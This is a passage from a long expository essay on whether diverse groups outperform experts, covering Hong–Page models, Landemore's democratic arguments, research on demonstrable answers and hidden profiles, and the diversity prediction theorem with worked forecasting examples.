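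Diminishing returns explain this conclusion. If the second sociologist adds less than the first and the tenth adds almost nothing, a fairly small panel can get most of the benefit of diversity, and a government that answers to nobody could appoint such a panel. The comparison also depends on how much each type contributes, which we can't learn by counting the types on a panel. If the first sociologist were worth only 1 point, the panel would do better to add a third economist, who is worth 2.

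### Experts can misjudge proposals too

A defender of the diversity argument could reply that if a problem is so hard that ordinary citizens can't recognise a good answer, experts may not be able to either. The critics' point that real groups lack a reliable value function would then apply to every group, and would be no reason to prefer a panel of experts to a diverse one.

The reply is correct in the extreme case. Suppose no solver on Hong and Page's ring can read the value of any point, including the ones she tries herself. She then moves and stops at random, and since the values run from 0 to 100, she ends at a point worth about 50 on average. So does everyone else, which means that no solver is better than another and it makes no difference who is on the team.

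More often, people can judge their own work to some extent but can't tell whose result is best. Suppose the members of Hong and Page's two teams work alone, and each team then picks one member's answer at random. In Hong and Page's representative run, the best solvers would then score 87.1 on average and the randomly chosen ones 85.6. The diverse team would lose its advantage, and the team with the higher average ability would win.

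In the knockout, an equal loss of recognition can also hurt a diverse group more, because it has more answers to choose from. If q falls from 1 to 0.9, a group with 64 different answers loses 47 per cent of its chance of success, and a group with 8 loses 27 per cent. A group of experts who all give the same answer loses nothing, because it has no comparison to make. Its chance of success is the chance that this answer is right.

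This doesn't settle the matter in favour of experts. Picking a team of the best solvers requires their scores on earlier problems that resemble the present one. Without such scores, a reputation for expertise may not indicate ability at the task. Experts may also be poor judges of ideas from outside their field. Baumann and Martignoni cite research showing that the tools firms use to evaluate new ideas often make them look worse than they are. If experts do the judging in a mixed group, they could push q below 0.5 for the kind of proposal that outsiders were included to provide.

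If people cannot recognise the better proposal, the diversity argument gives no reason to expect the diverse group to win. The choice between that group and the experts then depends on whether anyone can show that the experts are individually better. There is little modelling of this outside the Hong–Page tradition. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf notes that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small groups deliberating over yes-or-no questions, and proposes a framework for studying it.

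### Landemore's argument from uncertainty

Landemore argues that uncertainty favours diversity. She supports a lottery partly because nobody knows which ways of thinking future problems will require, so a panel of today's experts may lack them.

Landemore and Sakai make this argument using Plato's allegory of the cave, in which most people see only shadows and philosophers climb out into the light. They distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. They think experts are the most reliable under risk, but that power should shift towards ordinary citizens as uncertainty increases. In the darkest part of the cave, where uncertainty is greatest, citizens should decide first and by default. Experts should take on more as the problem becomes more predictable.

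They base this on a systematic review of the models that followed Hong and Page's. They collected 2,662 publications citing either the 2004 paper or Page's later book, then selected the relevant ones. They conclude that the results generally support the claims made for deliberative democracy but also support bringing experts back in certain contexts. They also acknowledge that neither Landemore nor Hong and Page have formally proved her extension, "numbers trump ability".

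"Uncertainty" can mean two things here. A city may not know whether its next problem will be flooding or crime, and so whether it will need engineers or social workers. Or it may have a list of proposals for reducing crime and be unable to tell which will work. Not knowing which problem will arise is a good reason to have many approaches available, and in the knockout it is the reason for raising n, since any of the 64 approaches might be the right one. But if the city can't tell which proposal will work, q is lower, and additional approaches stop helping as q approaches 0.5.

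The models in the Hong–Page tradition mostly concern the first kind of ignorance. In discussing unpredictable problems, Landemore and Sakai note that Hong and Page's best solvers can't apply their experience of past events to future ones. But once those solvers start on a new problem, they read its scores perfectly. The review's five questions concern the best mix of participants, the definitions of ability and diversity, the role of random selection, and whether numbers trump ability. None of them covers what happens when solvers misread the scores.

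In Landemore and Sakai's description of the model, the members nudge each other along until someone identifies the best answer "and everyone can see it". It is odd for this to happen in the darkest part of the cave, where experts cannot predict which approach will work but everyone must still recognise the best answer when it appears. Landemore and Sakai also say that people who reach the light of self-evident truth have left politics altogether. If so, recognition of the best answer within politics is never perfect, and the argument needs an account of how much recognition remains.

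Many problems combine an unpredictable search with an answer that people can check. The residents of Wooster Square could not have known in advance that someone would think of solar lamps, but once someone did, the city's accountant could say whether the city could afford them. Landemore's argument is strongest in these cases, because a random group brings unexpected ideas and the available tests weed out the bad ones. In an earlier paper on what she calls "democratic reason", Landemore writes that if including more people increases cognitive diversity, then more is "bound to be smarter", other things being equal. One of those other things, she notes, is the effort of communicating. Another is the effort of sorting through more proposals, which grows with the group and can cancel the benefit.

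Uncertainty can also favour variety if people can try several answers at once. Levinthal observes that a large organisation may have the money for many bets, but the few people who control its budget are unlikely to hold very different views about them. Inviting more proposals achieves little if they all have to pass the same test. Separate firms can each back the idea they believe in, and the results show which was right, so nobody needs to recognise the best idea beforehand. This works only if the failures are small enough to survive and the results arrive while people can still act on them.

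## Tasks on which people recognise a right answer

In the knockout among 64 answers, a group's chance of success depended heavily on q, the probability that the group prefers the correct answer to a wrong one. In human groups, q varies a great deal with the task. Psychologists have studied this variation since the 1980s by giving people the same problems alone and in groups, then measuring how often a group adopts a correct answer that only one or two of its members had.

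### What makes an answer demonstrable

In 1980 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished two kinds of group task. "Intellective" tasks, such as algebra problems, have an answer that people can show to be correct, and the group succeeds if it finds that answer. "Judgmental" tasks, such as jury decisions, have no answer of this kind, and the group succeeds if it reaches agreement. Laughlin and Alan Ellis later set out what it takes for an answer to be demonstrable. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, list their four conditions from 1986:

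- The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for working out the answer.
- It has enough information to work out the answer with that system.
- At least one member knows the correct answer and is able and willing to demonstrate it to the others.
- The others can recognise a correct answer when somebody presents it.

The fourth condition is recognising a right answer. The first condition partly fills the role of the common value function in Hong and Page's model, since people who agree on the rules of algebra also agree on how to mark an answer.

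A question can have a correct answer without meeting these conditions. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but the jurors often can't prove to each other which. Levine and Smith add that few tasks meet all four conditions, so they treat demonstrability as a matter of degree. It also depends on who is in the group. A mathematician can demonstrate a theorem about prime numbers to her colleagues more easily than to a random sample of citizens. Including more people may therefore bring in someone who can find the answer, but also people who won't recognise it.

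Motives matter too. Nate Meikle, a business professor, points out that a group member may want the right answer but want even more to please the boss. The University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) describes his paper, which treats demonstrability partly as something that members can improve by showing why their own proposals are correct and recognising when other people's are.

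### How many correct members a group needs

For some problems, a group usually adopts the correct answer if one member proposes it. Laughlin and Ellis called this pattern "truth wins". According to Levine and Smith, it applies to algebra and to puzzles whose solution is obvious once somebody states it. For vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, the correct answer usually needs two supporters ("truth-supported wins"). A member who knows what a rare word means can't prove it without a dictionary, but she is more believable if a second member remembers the same meaning. On judgmental tasks, the largest faction tends to win ("majority wins").

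These rules predict a group's answer from its members' answers. Let p be the chance that one person working alone is right, and suppose that the n members are right or wrong independently of each other. If truth wins, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If truth needs a supporter, we also have to subtract n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that exactly one member is right. For a group of five, the rules give:

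| Chance that one person is right | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

In the middle row, the same five people succeed 83 per cent of the time if one correct member is enough, but only 16 per cent if three must be correct. In the second case, the group would do better to pick one member at random and accept her answer.

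Levine and Smith give several reasons why the larger faction has the advantage on judgmental tasks, and none of these reasons requires that faction to be right. It has more arguments, more speaking time, and more power to reward or punish the others. People in the minority begin to doubt themselves, and everyone can see that siding with the majority is the quickest way to agree.

Diversity may not beat ability even when people recognise the right answer. If a group adopts the right answer whenever a member proposes it, five people who each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it succeed 41 per cent of the time, less often than one expert who is right half the time. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which individual ability mattered more than diversity on hard technical and mathematical problems, where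 right answers tend to be the easiest to demonstrate. The ideal group for such a problem contains people who are both able and different from each other.

### Laughlin's number and card problems

In one of Laughlin's tasks, each of ten letters stands for a different digit, and the solver has to work out the code. On each trial she proposes a sum in letters, such as E + G, and the experimenter gives the result, also in letters. She then proposes a hypothesis, such as "A is 1", and learns whether it is right. If E + G gives AC, then A must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. A group member who notices this can convince the others in one sentence.

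Laughlin and his colleagues gave two such problems to individuals and to groups of two to five in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. They also did better than pairs, but a fourth or fifth member made no further difference. Wiley and Jensen also found, in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), that groups of three beat pairs, people working alone and the best individuals on problems of this kind. "Truth wins" requires only that a group adopt its best member's answer, and these groups did more than that.

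Laughlin also studied problems in which groups have to discover a rule. In Levine and Smith's description, the experimenter has a rule in mind, such as "diamonds", and puts down the four of diamonds. The group guesses a rule, perhaps "fours", and tests it by playing the four of spades. The experimenter announces whether this card fits. Members can show that a guess conflicts with the cards played. If several guesses fit all the cards so far, members can't show which is right, so they tend to test the most popular one. The group still tends to adopt a correct guess in the end because no later card can conflict with it.

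*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working alone on induction tasks. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at avoiding hypotheses the evidence had ruled out, but only as good as the second best at finding correct ones. Groups may therefore be better at rejecting errors than at recognising the truth. Rejecting errors is useful, but if many wrong answers are consistent with the evidence, the group still needs a way to choose among the answers that remain.

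### The selection task

The best-known evidence that groups can recognise an answer most people miss comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In the usual version, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are given the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

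Many people choose the A, or the A and the 4, but the correct answer is the A and the 7. This answer is hard to find, but it can be explained in two sentences. Nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number too. A vowel on the back of the 7 would break it.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of the task to students in 1998. About 9 per cent of those working alone got it right, compared with 75 per cent of the groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites a group figure of 70 per cent, which comes from one of the study's group conditions. The groups had five or six members, so if each member had a 9 per cent chance of knowing the answer, "truth wins" would predict a success rate of about 40 per cent. Many groups must therefore have worked out an answer that nobody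 had at the start, which fits Moshman and Geil's conclusion that the members reasoned together rather than imitating each other or giving in to pressure.

Later studies found smaller but still large gains from discussion. Massolo and colleagues report success rates of 9 per cent for individuals and 50 per cent for groups in one study, and 20 and 63 per cent in another. They add that most people, including experts in the psychology of reasoning, underestimate how much discussion helps on this task.

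People can also get this benefit without arguing face to face. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, participants in competitive auctions based on the selection task learned as much as people who discussed it in groups. They learned mainly from pooled information and from payoffs, which scored their answers, so they could tell which were right without anybody explaining why. Even in groups that talk, how the right answer spreads is less clear than it seems. Aramovich and Larson (2013) note in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few studies have directly observed the conversations, so we don't know how often correct members actually demonstrate their solutions.

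Massolo and colleagues then tested a different logical task, in which students judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises. In one example, the premises are that no writers act and that some famous women do, and the conclusion is that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who doesn't act.

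In the first study, 119 Argentinian students worked alone and 120 worked in groups of three to five. Groups judged 81 per cent of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68 per cent for individuals. But groups did worse on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, averaging 0.99 correct out of two, compared with 1.22 for individuals. A second study with 115 students found a small difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that groups do worse on these arguments is weak, partly because the first study's tests counted every student separately although the members of each group gave one joint answer, but discussion clearly didn't help. Logic provides a definite test of validity, yet the groups often failed to apply it when they already believed the conclusion.

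### When each member has part of the evidence

Everyone in the selection task sees the same four cards, but in many real decisions each member knows something that the others don't, which is one of the main reasons for forming a diverse group. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus designed an experiment to test whether groups use such knowledge. In its set-up, called a "hidden profile", a group can see which option is best only if its members pool what they know.

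*Consensus*, a set of lecture slides (Tisdall, 2026), gives the example of a hiring committee comparing two candidates. Mary has seven good qualities and Joan has four. Suppose all three committee members know about Joan's four, while one knows three of Mary's and the other two know two each, with no overlap. Each member then thinks Joan is ahead, by four to three or four to two. They will see that Mary leads by seven to four only if they pool all their information.

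Groups usually fail to do this. Tisdall reports on a 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu and colleagues, which covered 65 studies and 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also talked far more about facts that everyone knew than about facts only one member had, a difference of about two standard deviations.

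Groups mention shared facts more often partly by chance, since any of the people who know a fact might bring it up. But Levine and Smith point out that groups are also more likely to repeat a shared fact after somebody has mentioned it. Other members can confirm it, which makes the fact seem more reliable and the person who raised it seem more competent. Nobody can confirm a fact that only one member knows, so the group may find it hardest to trust the information that a diverse member was included to provide.

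Groups with all the facts did much better, so the poor results don't show that members were unable to recognise the better candidate. The groups that did poorly had enough information between them to meet Laughlin and Ellis's second condition, but they didn't pool it. This failure is partly avoidable. Levine and Smith cite studies in which groups relied less on shared facts if they knew who was an expert on what, if a leader repeated the unshared facts, or if the discussion lasted longer. It also helped to tell groups that the task had a demonstrably correct answer. This was true in the laboratory because the experimenters had decided which candidate was better. A real hiring committee doesn't have this assurance, and its members may disagree about how to weigh modesty against independence.

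### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633. You could try dividing by each prime number in turn until the 24th, 89, works. Or you could notice that 8,633 is 8,649 − 16, which is 93² − 4², and so equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), or 89 × 97. Someone who knows this trick may find the answer in a minute, but anyone can check it with a single multiplication.

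This is an ideal problem for a diverse group. Its members can search in different ways and don't need to understand each other's methods, because anyone can test the result.

In other problems, people can compare two answers but can't tell whether they have found the best one. For example, there are more than 43 billion possible round trips through 15 towns. It is easy to measure two of them and pick the shorter, but nobody knows a quick, general way to confirm that a given route is the shortest. Levine and Smith give the example of brewers testing beer recipes. Even if the brewers agree on which of two beers tastes better, they can't rule out a better recipe that nobody has tried. Hong and Page's relay can work on such problems because it needs only reliable comparisons.

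For many practical questions, checking an answer takes at least as long as finding it. A chemist may think of a new drug in an afternoon, but showing that it is safe takes years of trials. Until then, her colleagues can only judge her reasons for thinking it is safe.

In mathematics, how easily people can check an answer depends on its form. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A mathematician can run this check herself even if she couldn't have found the proof and doesn't trust OpenAI, but she still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has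 not released*. Specialists have to read those arguments line by line, which can take months for a long proof.

### Whether people judge arguments better than they make them

If a group has no quick way to check an answer, its members have to rely on each other's arguments. *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore, 2012) is optimistic about how well this works. It uses the theory, which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier developed with Dan Sperber, that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and for deciding when to be persuaded. A speaker trying to persuade others has little use for reasons against her own view, so she mostly thinks of reasons in its favour, a tendency called confirmation bias. A listener, however, benefits from accepting a good argument, even one that changes her mind, and from rejecting a bad one.

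Mercier and Landemore claim that confirmation bias affects the arguments people produce much more than how they evaluate other people's arguments. Someone who reasons alone has nobody to challenge her one-sided arguments. In a group with different opinions, each side finds the flaws in the other's case. If the members already agree, they give each other more reasons for the shared view and become more extreme or confident.

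The theory fits the results on the selection task. It can also explain Massolo and colleagues' results if everyone in a group believed the false answer, so that nobody argued against it. But those results count against the claim about listeners. The students only had to evaluate arguments, and even those working alone were more likely to accept an argument if they believed its conclusion. Mercier and Landemore themselves write that people tend to reject information that conflicts with what they already think. This is often sensible, but it makes a surprising truth harder to recognise.

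They acknowledge that politics differs from logic, and that we may never know for certain whether it was right to invade Iraq or to bail out the banks in 2008. They still think that the findings from logical problems carry over in part, and ask the reader to accept only that political questions have better and worse answers. This doesn't show that people can recognise the better ones, because a jury's question also has a correct answer and jurors may still be unable to recognise it.

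Mercier and Landemore's evidence on open questions comes from Deliberative Polls, citizens' juries and similar events. Because nobody knows the right answer to these questions, they rely on the general view of observers, including experts, that the citizens ended up with better-informed beliefs and convincing conclusions. This is some evidence that the discussions went well, but the observers didn't know the right answer either, so their approval can't show that the citizens recognised the right policy. Relying on experts' approval is also awkward for anyone who wants to show that citizens can outdo experts. In a footnote, Mercier and Landemore concede that the studies comparing deliberation with information alone show a change in attitudes rather than an improvement.

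Better evidence comes from questions that the researchers can settle but the group can't. Mercier and Landemore cite a 1989 experiment in which people estimated how many Americans died from various causes, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and almost a third of them beat their best member. *Thinking together*, a 2026 study of how group discussion affects people's ability to spot fake news, lists other studies in which discussion improved lie detection, medical diagnosis, and economic and political forecasts.

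Arguments can help in such cases without proving anything. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* (Richardson and Keil, 2022) gives the example of a group that wants to know how far New York is from Cleveland. If a member knows the distance from New York to Chicago, the group can't work out the answer, but it can rule out some guesses that are much too high or too low. The paper also cites a study in which the average estimate from four small discussion groups was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual estimates.

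So the claim extends to some questions without a demonstrable answer, as long as people know enough related facts to expose bad guesses. We know this because researchers later compared the answers with the truth. On questions where nobody has made that comparison, an argument may persuade people because it is good or just because it suits what they already believe.

Some politically important questions have a demonstrable answer. In the climate stabilisation task, people have to work out how emissions must change for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to level off. The amount keeps rising as long as more carbon dioxide enters the air than leaves it, just as a bath keeps filling while more water flows in than drains away, so it isn't enough for emissions to stop rising. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, 38 per cent of individuals gave the right answer at the second attempt, compared with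 65 per cent of pairs and 75 per cent of larger groups. The gap between individuals and groups was statistically significant. Solving the task doesn't settle how quickly a country should cut its emissions, which also depends on costs, technology and what people owe to future generations.

People seem to have some sense of which questions benefit from discussion. Richardson and Keil asked adults and children aged seven to ten whether a character should consult five people who talk together or collect separate answers. For puzzles such as a simple sudoku, all age groups preferred the discussion, even over separate answers from 50 people. For questions such as the world's favourite fruit, adults and the older children preferred separate answers.

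### A test for any question

Imagine that a stranger with no reputation joins the group and already knows the correct answer. Four questions help to predict whether the group will accept it:

1. Would the members agree on how to check whether she is right?
2. Could they carry out this check before they have to decide?
3. Would the result persuade someone who had preferred a different answer?
4. If an equally confident stranger proposed a wrong answer, would the check expose it?

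Finding the factors of 8,633 meets all four conditions. A jury's task may not meet the second, because the evidence that would settle the case no longer exists. The students who judged believable but invalid arguments did not meet the fourth, although they had a definite standard to apply.

A single decision can involve both kinds of question. In Wooster Square, the question of whether the city could afford solar lamps passed the test, but whether they would stop the muggings failed on the second count.

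## Why estimation needs a different diversity result

Although the residents of Wooster Square could not check the effect of solar lamps in advance, each could have guessed how many muggings there would be the next year, and someone could have averaged the guesses. Nobody would have needed to recognise the best guess or even hear the others. Duijf cites the classic case from 1907, in which Francis Galton looked at people's guesses of an ox's weight, and the average of many guesses was more accurate than the estimates of individual experts.

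A defender of diversity can therefore rely on averaging instead of the relay. Averaging suits estimation tasks, in which people produce a number or a probability that they can compare with the truth only later, if at all. Hong and Page have a separate theorem for these tasks, which does not assume a common value function but has a weaker conclusion than the theorem about problem solvers.

### When a group should stop talking

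In *Deliberation and disagreement*, Landemore and Page (2015) argue that discussion should end differently in problem solving than in prediction. In pure problem solving, consensus is the ideal outcome. On predictive tasks, a group should generally not keep talking until everyone agrees, and agreement is unlikely to improve the prediction. The group may do better to stop at what they call "positive dissensus", a disagreement that prepares the way for a more accurate combined prediction.

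Agreement is worth more in problem solving than in forecasting, because members of a relay who can all read the scores stop together only when none of them can find anything better. Forecasters may agree only because the most confident person wore the others down. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2, 10 and 30 per cent, which averages 14 per cent. If they argue until all three say 30, whatever the other two knew no longer affects the group's estimate. If they settle on 14 instead, the estimate is the same as if they had never agreed. Discussion can still help by correcting a plain mistake or bringing out a fact that only one of them had, so Landemore and Page's proposal is compatible with a long discussion before the averaging.

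Landemore (2009) had already made a similar division in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, which treats deliberation as a tool for solving problems and majority rule as a tool for prediction. She thinks a group should use them one after the other. In her example, friends lost in a forest agree after some discussion to keep walking, but they can't agree whether to go north or north-west, so they vote. She also notes that people who deliberate can throw out bad information and weak arguments, while a vote counts good and bad input alike. Averaging means the group no longer has to recognise the best estimate, but it has the same drawback as voting, because the worst estimate counts just as much as the best.

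### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose n people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Their estimates are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and the mean of these is c. The theorem relates three quantities:

- The group's squared error is (c − θ)².
- The average squared error is the mean of (sᵢ − θ)² over all members.
- The diversity is the mean of (sᵢ − c)² over all members, which is the variance of the estimates.

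To derive the theorem, split each member's error into her distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Squaring both sides gives

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)².

Now average over the members. The factor (c − θ) is the same for everyone, and the distances (sᵢ − c) average to zero because c is the mean. The middle term therefore disappears, leaving the average squared error equal to the diversity plus the group's squared error. Rearranged, this is the diversity prediction theorem:

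group's squared error = average squared error − diversity.

Romaniega points out that this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It holds for any set of estimates, however inaccurate. Since a variance is never negative, the group's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members.

For the three forecasts of 2, 10 and 30 per cent, the distances from the mean are 12, 4 and 16 percentage points. The diversity is therefore (0.0144 + 0.0016 + 0.0256)/3, or 0.0139. If we set θ at 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 when it doesn't, the errors are:

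| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the 2% forecast | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| Squared error of the 10% forecast | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| Squared error of the 30% forecast | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| Average squared error | 0.0335 | 0.7535 |
| Diversity | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| Squared error of the mean | 0.0196 | 0.7396 |

Anyone can calculate the diversity of the three forecasts today, and it is the same whether or not there is a catastrophe. The squared error of the mean is almost 38 times larger if there is one, and the forecasts don't show which outcome will happen. The theorem guarantees that the mean's squared error is 0.0139 lower than the members' average squared error, but it doesn't determine how large the mean's error is.

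The theorem also compares the mean only with a member picked at random, who is easier to beat than the team of best solvers in the Hong–Page model. If there is no catastrophe, the forecasters who said 2 and 10 per cent both do better than the mean, and if there is one, the forecaster who said 30 per cent does. Anyone who could tell which forecaster was best would do better to follow her than to average. The theorem supports averaging for people who can't tell, but it doesn't show that diversity beats ability.

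Forecasting a single event is in one respect less favourable to averaging than guessing the weight of an ox. Some people guess too high a weight and others too low, so their errors can cancel. But a probability lies between 0 and 1, and the event either happens or doesn't, so all three forecasts are too high if there is no catastrophe and too low if there is one. The mean forecast still has a smaller squared error than the forecasters have on average, because squaring gives large errors more weight. This advantage disappears if we measure error by plain distance. Without a catastrophe, the three forecasters are off by 2, 10 and 30 percentage points, an average of 14, and the mean is also off by 14.

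Errors can cancel if we compare the forecasts with the probability that the available evidence justifies. If that probability is 12 per cent, the forecasters are off by 10 points on average, but their mean is off by only 2. People probably have this cancelling in mind when they trust an average of probabilities. But if the justified probability is 1 per cent, all three forecasts are too high, and both the mean and the average forecaster are off by 13 points. Nobody observes the justified probability, even after the event.

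### Why more diversity can mean more error

Romaniega objects that a group can't use the theorem to improve its estimate simply by adding diversity, because diversity and average error depend on the same estimates, and nobody can hold one fixed while changing the other. A new member with an unusual view raises the diversity, but she may raise the average error by more.

Suppose a fourth forecaster joins and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 90 per cent:

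| | Three forecasters | Four forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 33% |
| Diversity | 0.0139 | 0.1187 |
| Squared error of the mean if there is no catastrophe | 0.0196 | 0.1089 |
| Squared error of the mean if there is a catastrophe | 0.7396 | 0.4489 |

The diversity is now more than eight times as large. The group's estimate is much worse if there is no catastrophe and better if there is one, so we can't tell without knowing the outcome whether she improved the panel. In Romaniega's example with two estimates, the diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error grows more than fortyfold, from 0.0025 to 0.1056.

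He adds that ability and diversity don't have equal roles in the equation. The members' average squared error is an upper limit on the group's error. If the members become more accurate, this limit falls, and a large enough improvement must reduce the group's error too. An increase in diversity doesn't guarantee a smaller group error. Diversity can never exceed the average squared error, so a panel whose members disagree widely must include people who are badly wrong. The four forecasters' average squared error, for example, will be at least 0.1187 whatever happens. We can therefore use the members' disagreement to work out in advance a minimum for their average error, but nothing more about their accuracy.

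In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, Page explains the madness of crowds by saying that a large collective error needs a large average error and little diversity, so it comes from "like-minded individuals who are all incorrect". But the average error only has to be much larger than the diversity, and the diversity may also be large. In *The Diversity Bonus*, however, Page considers how to choose three students to make a prediction together. He warns that choosing the three with the most diversity makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate, and recommends the group whose diversity comes closest to matching its average error. By the theorem, this group has the smallest collective error, but finding it requires knowing how wrong each student was.

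Landemore uses the optimistic version against the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that voters share systematic mistakes about economics. She replies that a crowd can make systematic mistakes only if its members are inaccurate and also lack diversity, which she considers implausible in a liberal society that encourages dissent. The theorem does imply that a crowd that goes badly wrong must have inaccurate members, but those members may still disagree a great deal.

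### Where offsetting errors come from

The usual explanation for the success of averages is that people's mistakes are random. Landemore calls this the "miracle of aggregation". If one of the lost friends knows that north is right and the others guess and split evenly, her vote decides the matter. But the others won't always split evenly. If there are four of them and each tosses a coin, the group of five chooses correctly about 69 per cent of the time. If the four share a mistaken belief about where the sun sets, she loses the vote four to one.

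Hong and Page's explanation doesn't rely on random mistakes. In *Interpreted and generated signals*, Hong and Page (2009) contrast two kinds of information people might bring to a decision. A generated signal is like the reading of an imperfect thermometer, which shows the true temperature plus some error. An interpreted signal is a prediction someone makes by applying her own model to the facts she has looked at. Economists often assume that, given the truth, different people's signals are independent. Hong and Page consider this a reasonable starting point for generated signals but unlikely to hold for interpreted ones. If two interpreted signals are independent of each other, their correctness is negatively correlated, so one person is more likely than usual to be right when the other is wrong.

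For example, suppose a dam overflows exactly when heavy rain falls and its gate sticks. Each happens on half of all days, independently of the other. A hydrologist who looks only at the rain predicts an overflow whenever it is heavy, and an engineer who looks only at the gate predicts one whenever it sticks. The hydrologist is wrong when heavy rain falls and the gate works, and the engineer is wrong when the gate sticks without heavy rain. Each is wrong on one day in four, but they are never wrong on the same day. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one day in sixteen.

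Landemore adapts an example of Page's to show how such errors can make a majority vote more accurate. Three voters predict whether presidential candidates will be competent. The candidates are of 16 types, one for each combination of four levels of fiscal conservatism and four of social progressiveness. She stipulates that a candidate will be competent if he is at least moderately conservative on fiscal matters and at least a little progressive on social ones. Voter A looks only at social issues and is right about 10 of the 16 types. Voter B looks only at fiscal issues and is right about 14. Voter C looks at a mixture of both and is also right about 14. No two voters are wrong about the same type, so the majority is right about all 16.

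Landemore says that she crafted the example carefully and chose the standard of competence arbitrarily. The result depends on that standard. If the voters and their votes stay the same, but a candidate is in fact competent whenever he is at least moderately progressive, then voter A is right about all 16 types, the other two are right about 8 each, and the majority is right about only 10. The majority now does slightly worse than its average member, which is possible with a vote but not with the squared error of a mean. The voters' models differ as much as before. Whether their errors offset depends on how those models relate to the facts, and the voters can't learn this by comparing their models with each other.

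The gain also shrinks when people rely on the same sources or assumptions. If voter A copied voter B, the majority in Landemore's original example would always side with B and be right about 14 types instead of 16. Landemore points out that a limited number of factors bear on a question such as a candidate's competence. As a crowd grows, its members increasingly use the same factors, and their errors become positively correlated unless they find quite different ways of looking at the problem. She adds that majority rule amplifies any prejudice citizens share.

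A wide spread of estimates doesn't rule this out. Two forecasters might say 2 and 30 per cent because they disagree about how well governments would respond to a dangerous AI system, while both assume that no such system will exist for decades. If that assumption is wrong, both estimates may be too low. The diversity term measures the distance between their estimates, which can be large even when they share most of their reasoning.

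### Diversity and expertise on yes-or-no questions

Some decisions, such as whether to approve a drug, call for a yes or no instead of a number. Duijf cites a proof by John Weymark that Hong and Page's problem-solving model doesn't apply to questions with two possible answers. When Duijf ran a version of the model with ten possible answers, diverse and expert teams did equally well. He also cites simulations by Keuschnigg and Ganser in which diversity mattered mainly when groups averaged their predictions, and much less when they voted between a few options.

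Duijf therefore built his own model, in which members decide by consulting sources such as newspapers, measurements or other people. Each source has a fixed probability of supporting the correct answer. A member consults five sources and sides with the majority. She doesn't have to recognise the correct answer, and she treats all evidence as equally strong.

Duijf's simulations used teams of nine, with either 13 or 17 sources. The average reliability of the sources ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, and in each setting the best source was 20 points more reliable than the worst. The expert team consisted of the nine possible members with the highest individual chances of being right. The diverse teams had members whose sources overlapped as little as possible. The teams decided by voting on their opinions, by pooling their evidence and counting each item once, or by pooling it and counting an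 item each time a member reported it.

Diverse teams won when the average source was right 70 or 75 per cent of the time, and expert teams won when it was right 55 or 60 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent, expert teams were slightly ahead, except that diverse teams won with 17 sources if the members shared their evidence. Duijf was surprised that how teams decided otherwise made almost no difference to which type won.

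The experts' weakness was that they relied on largely the same sources. Any two of them disagreed at most a quarter of the time, and a vote among all nine beat the best individual by at most 1.7 percentage points. When the experts pooled their evidence, they had only the nine best sources, while the diverse teams had all 13 or 17, though the additional sources helped only if they were good enough.

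A smaller calculation shows how good they have to be. If three independent sources are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of them is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Adding two more sources changes this as follows:

| Reliability of each additional source | How often the majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72.1% |
| 60% | 78.1% |
| 65% | 81.0% |
| 70% | 83.7% |

Adding two sources that are each right 60 per cent of the time makes the group slightly less accurate, even though each source is better than a coin toss. The group could avoid this by giving them less weight, but only if it knew which sources were weaker.

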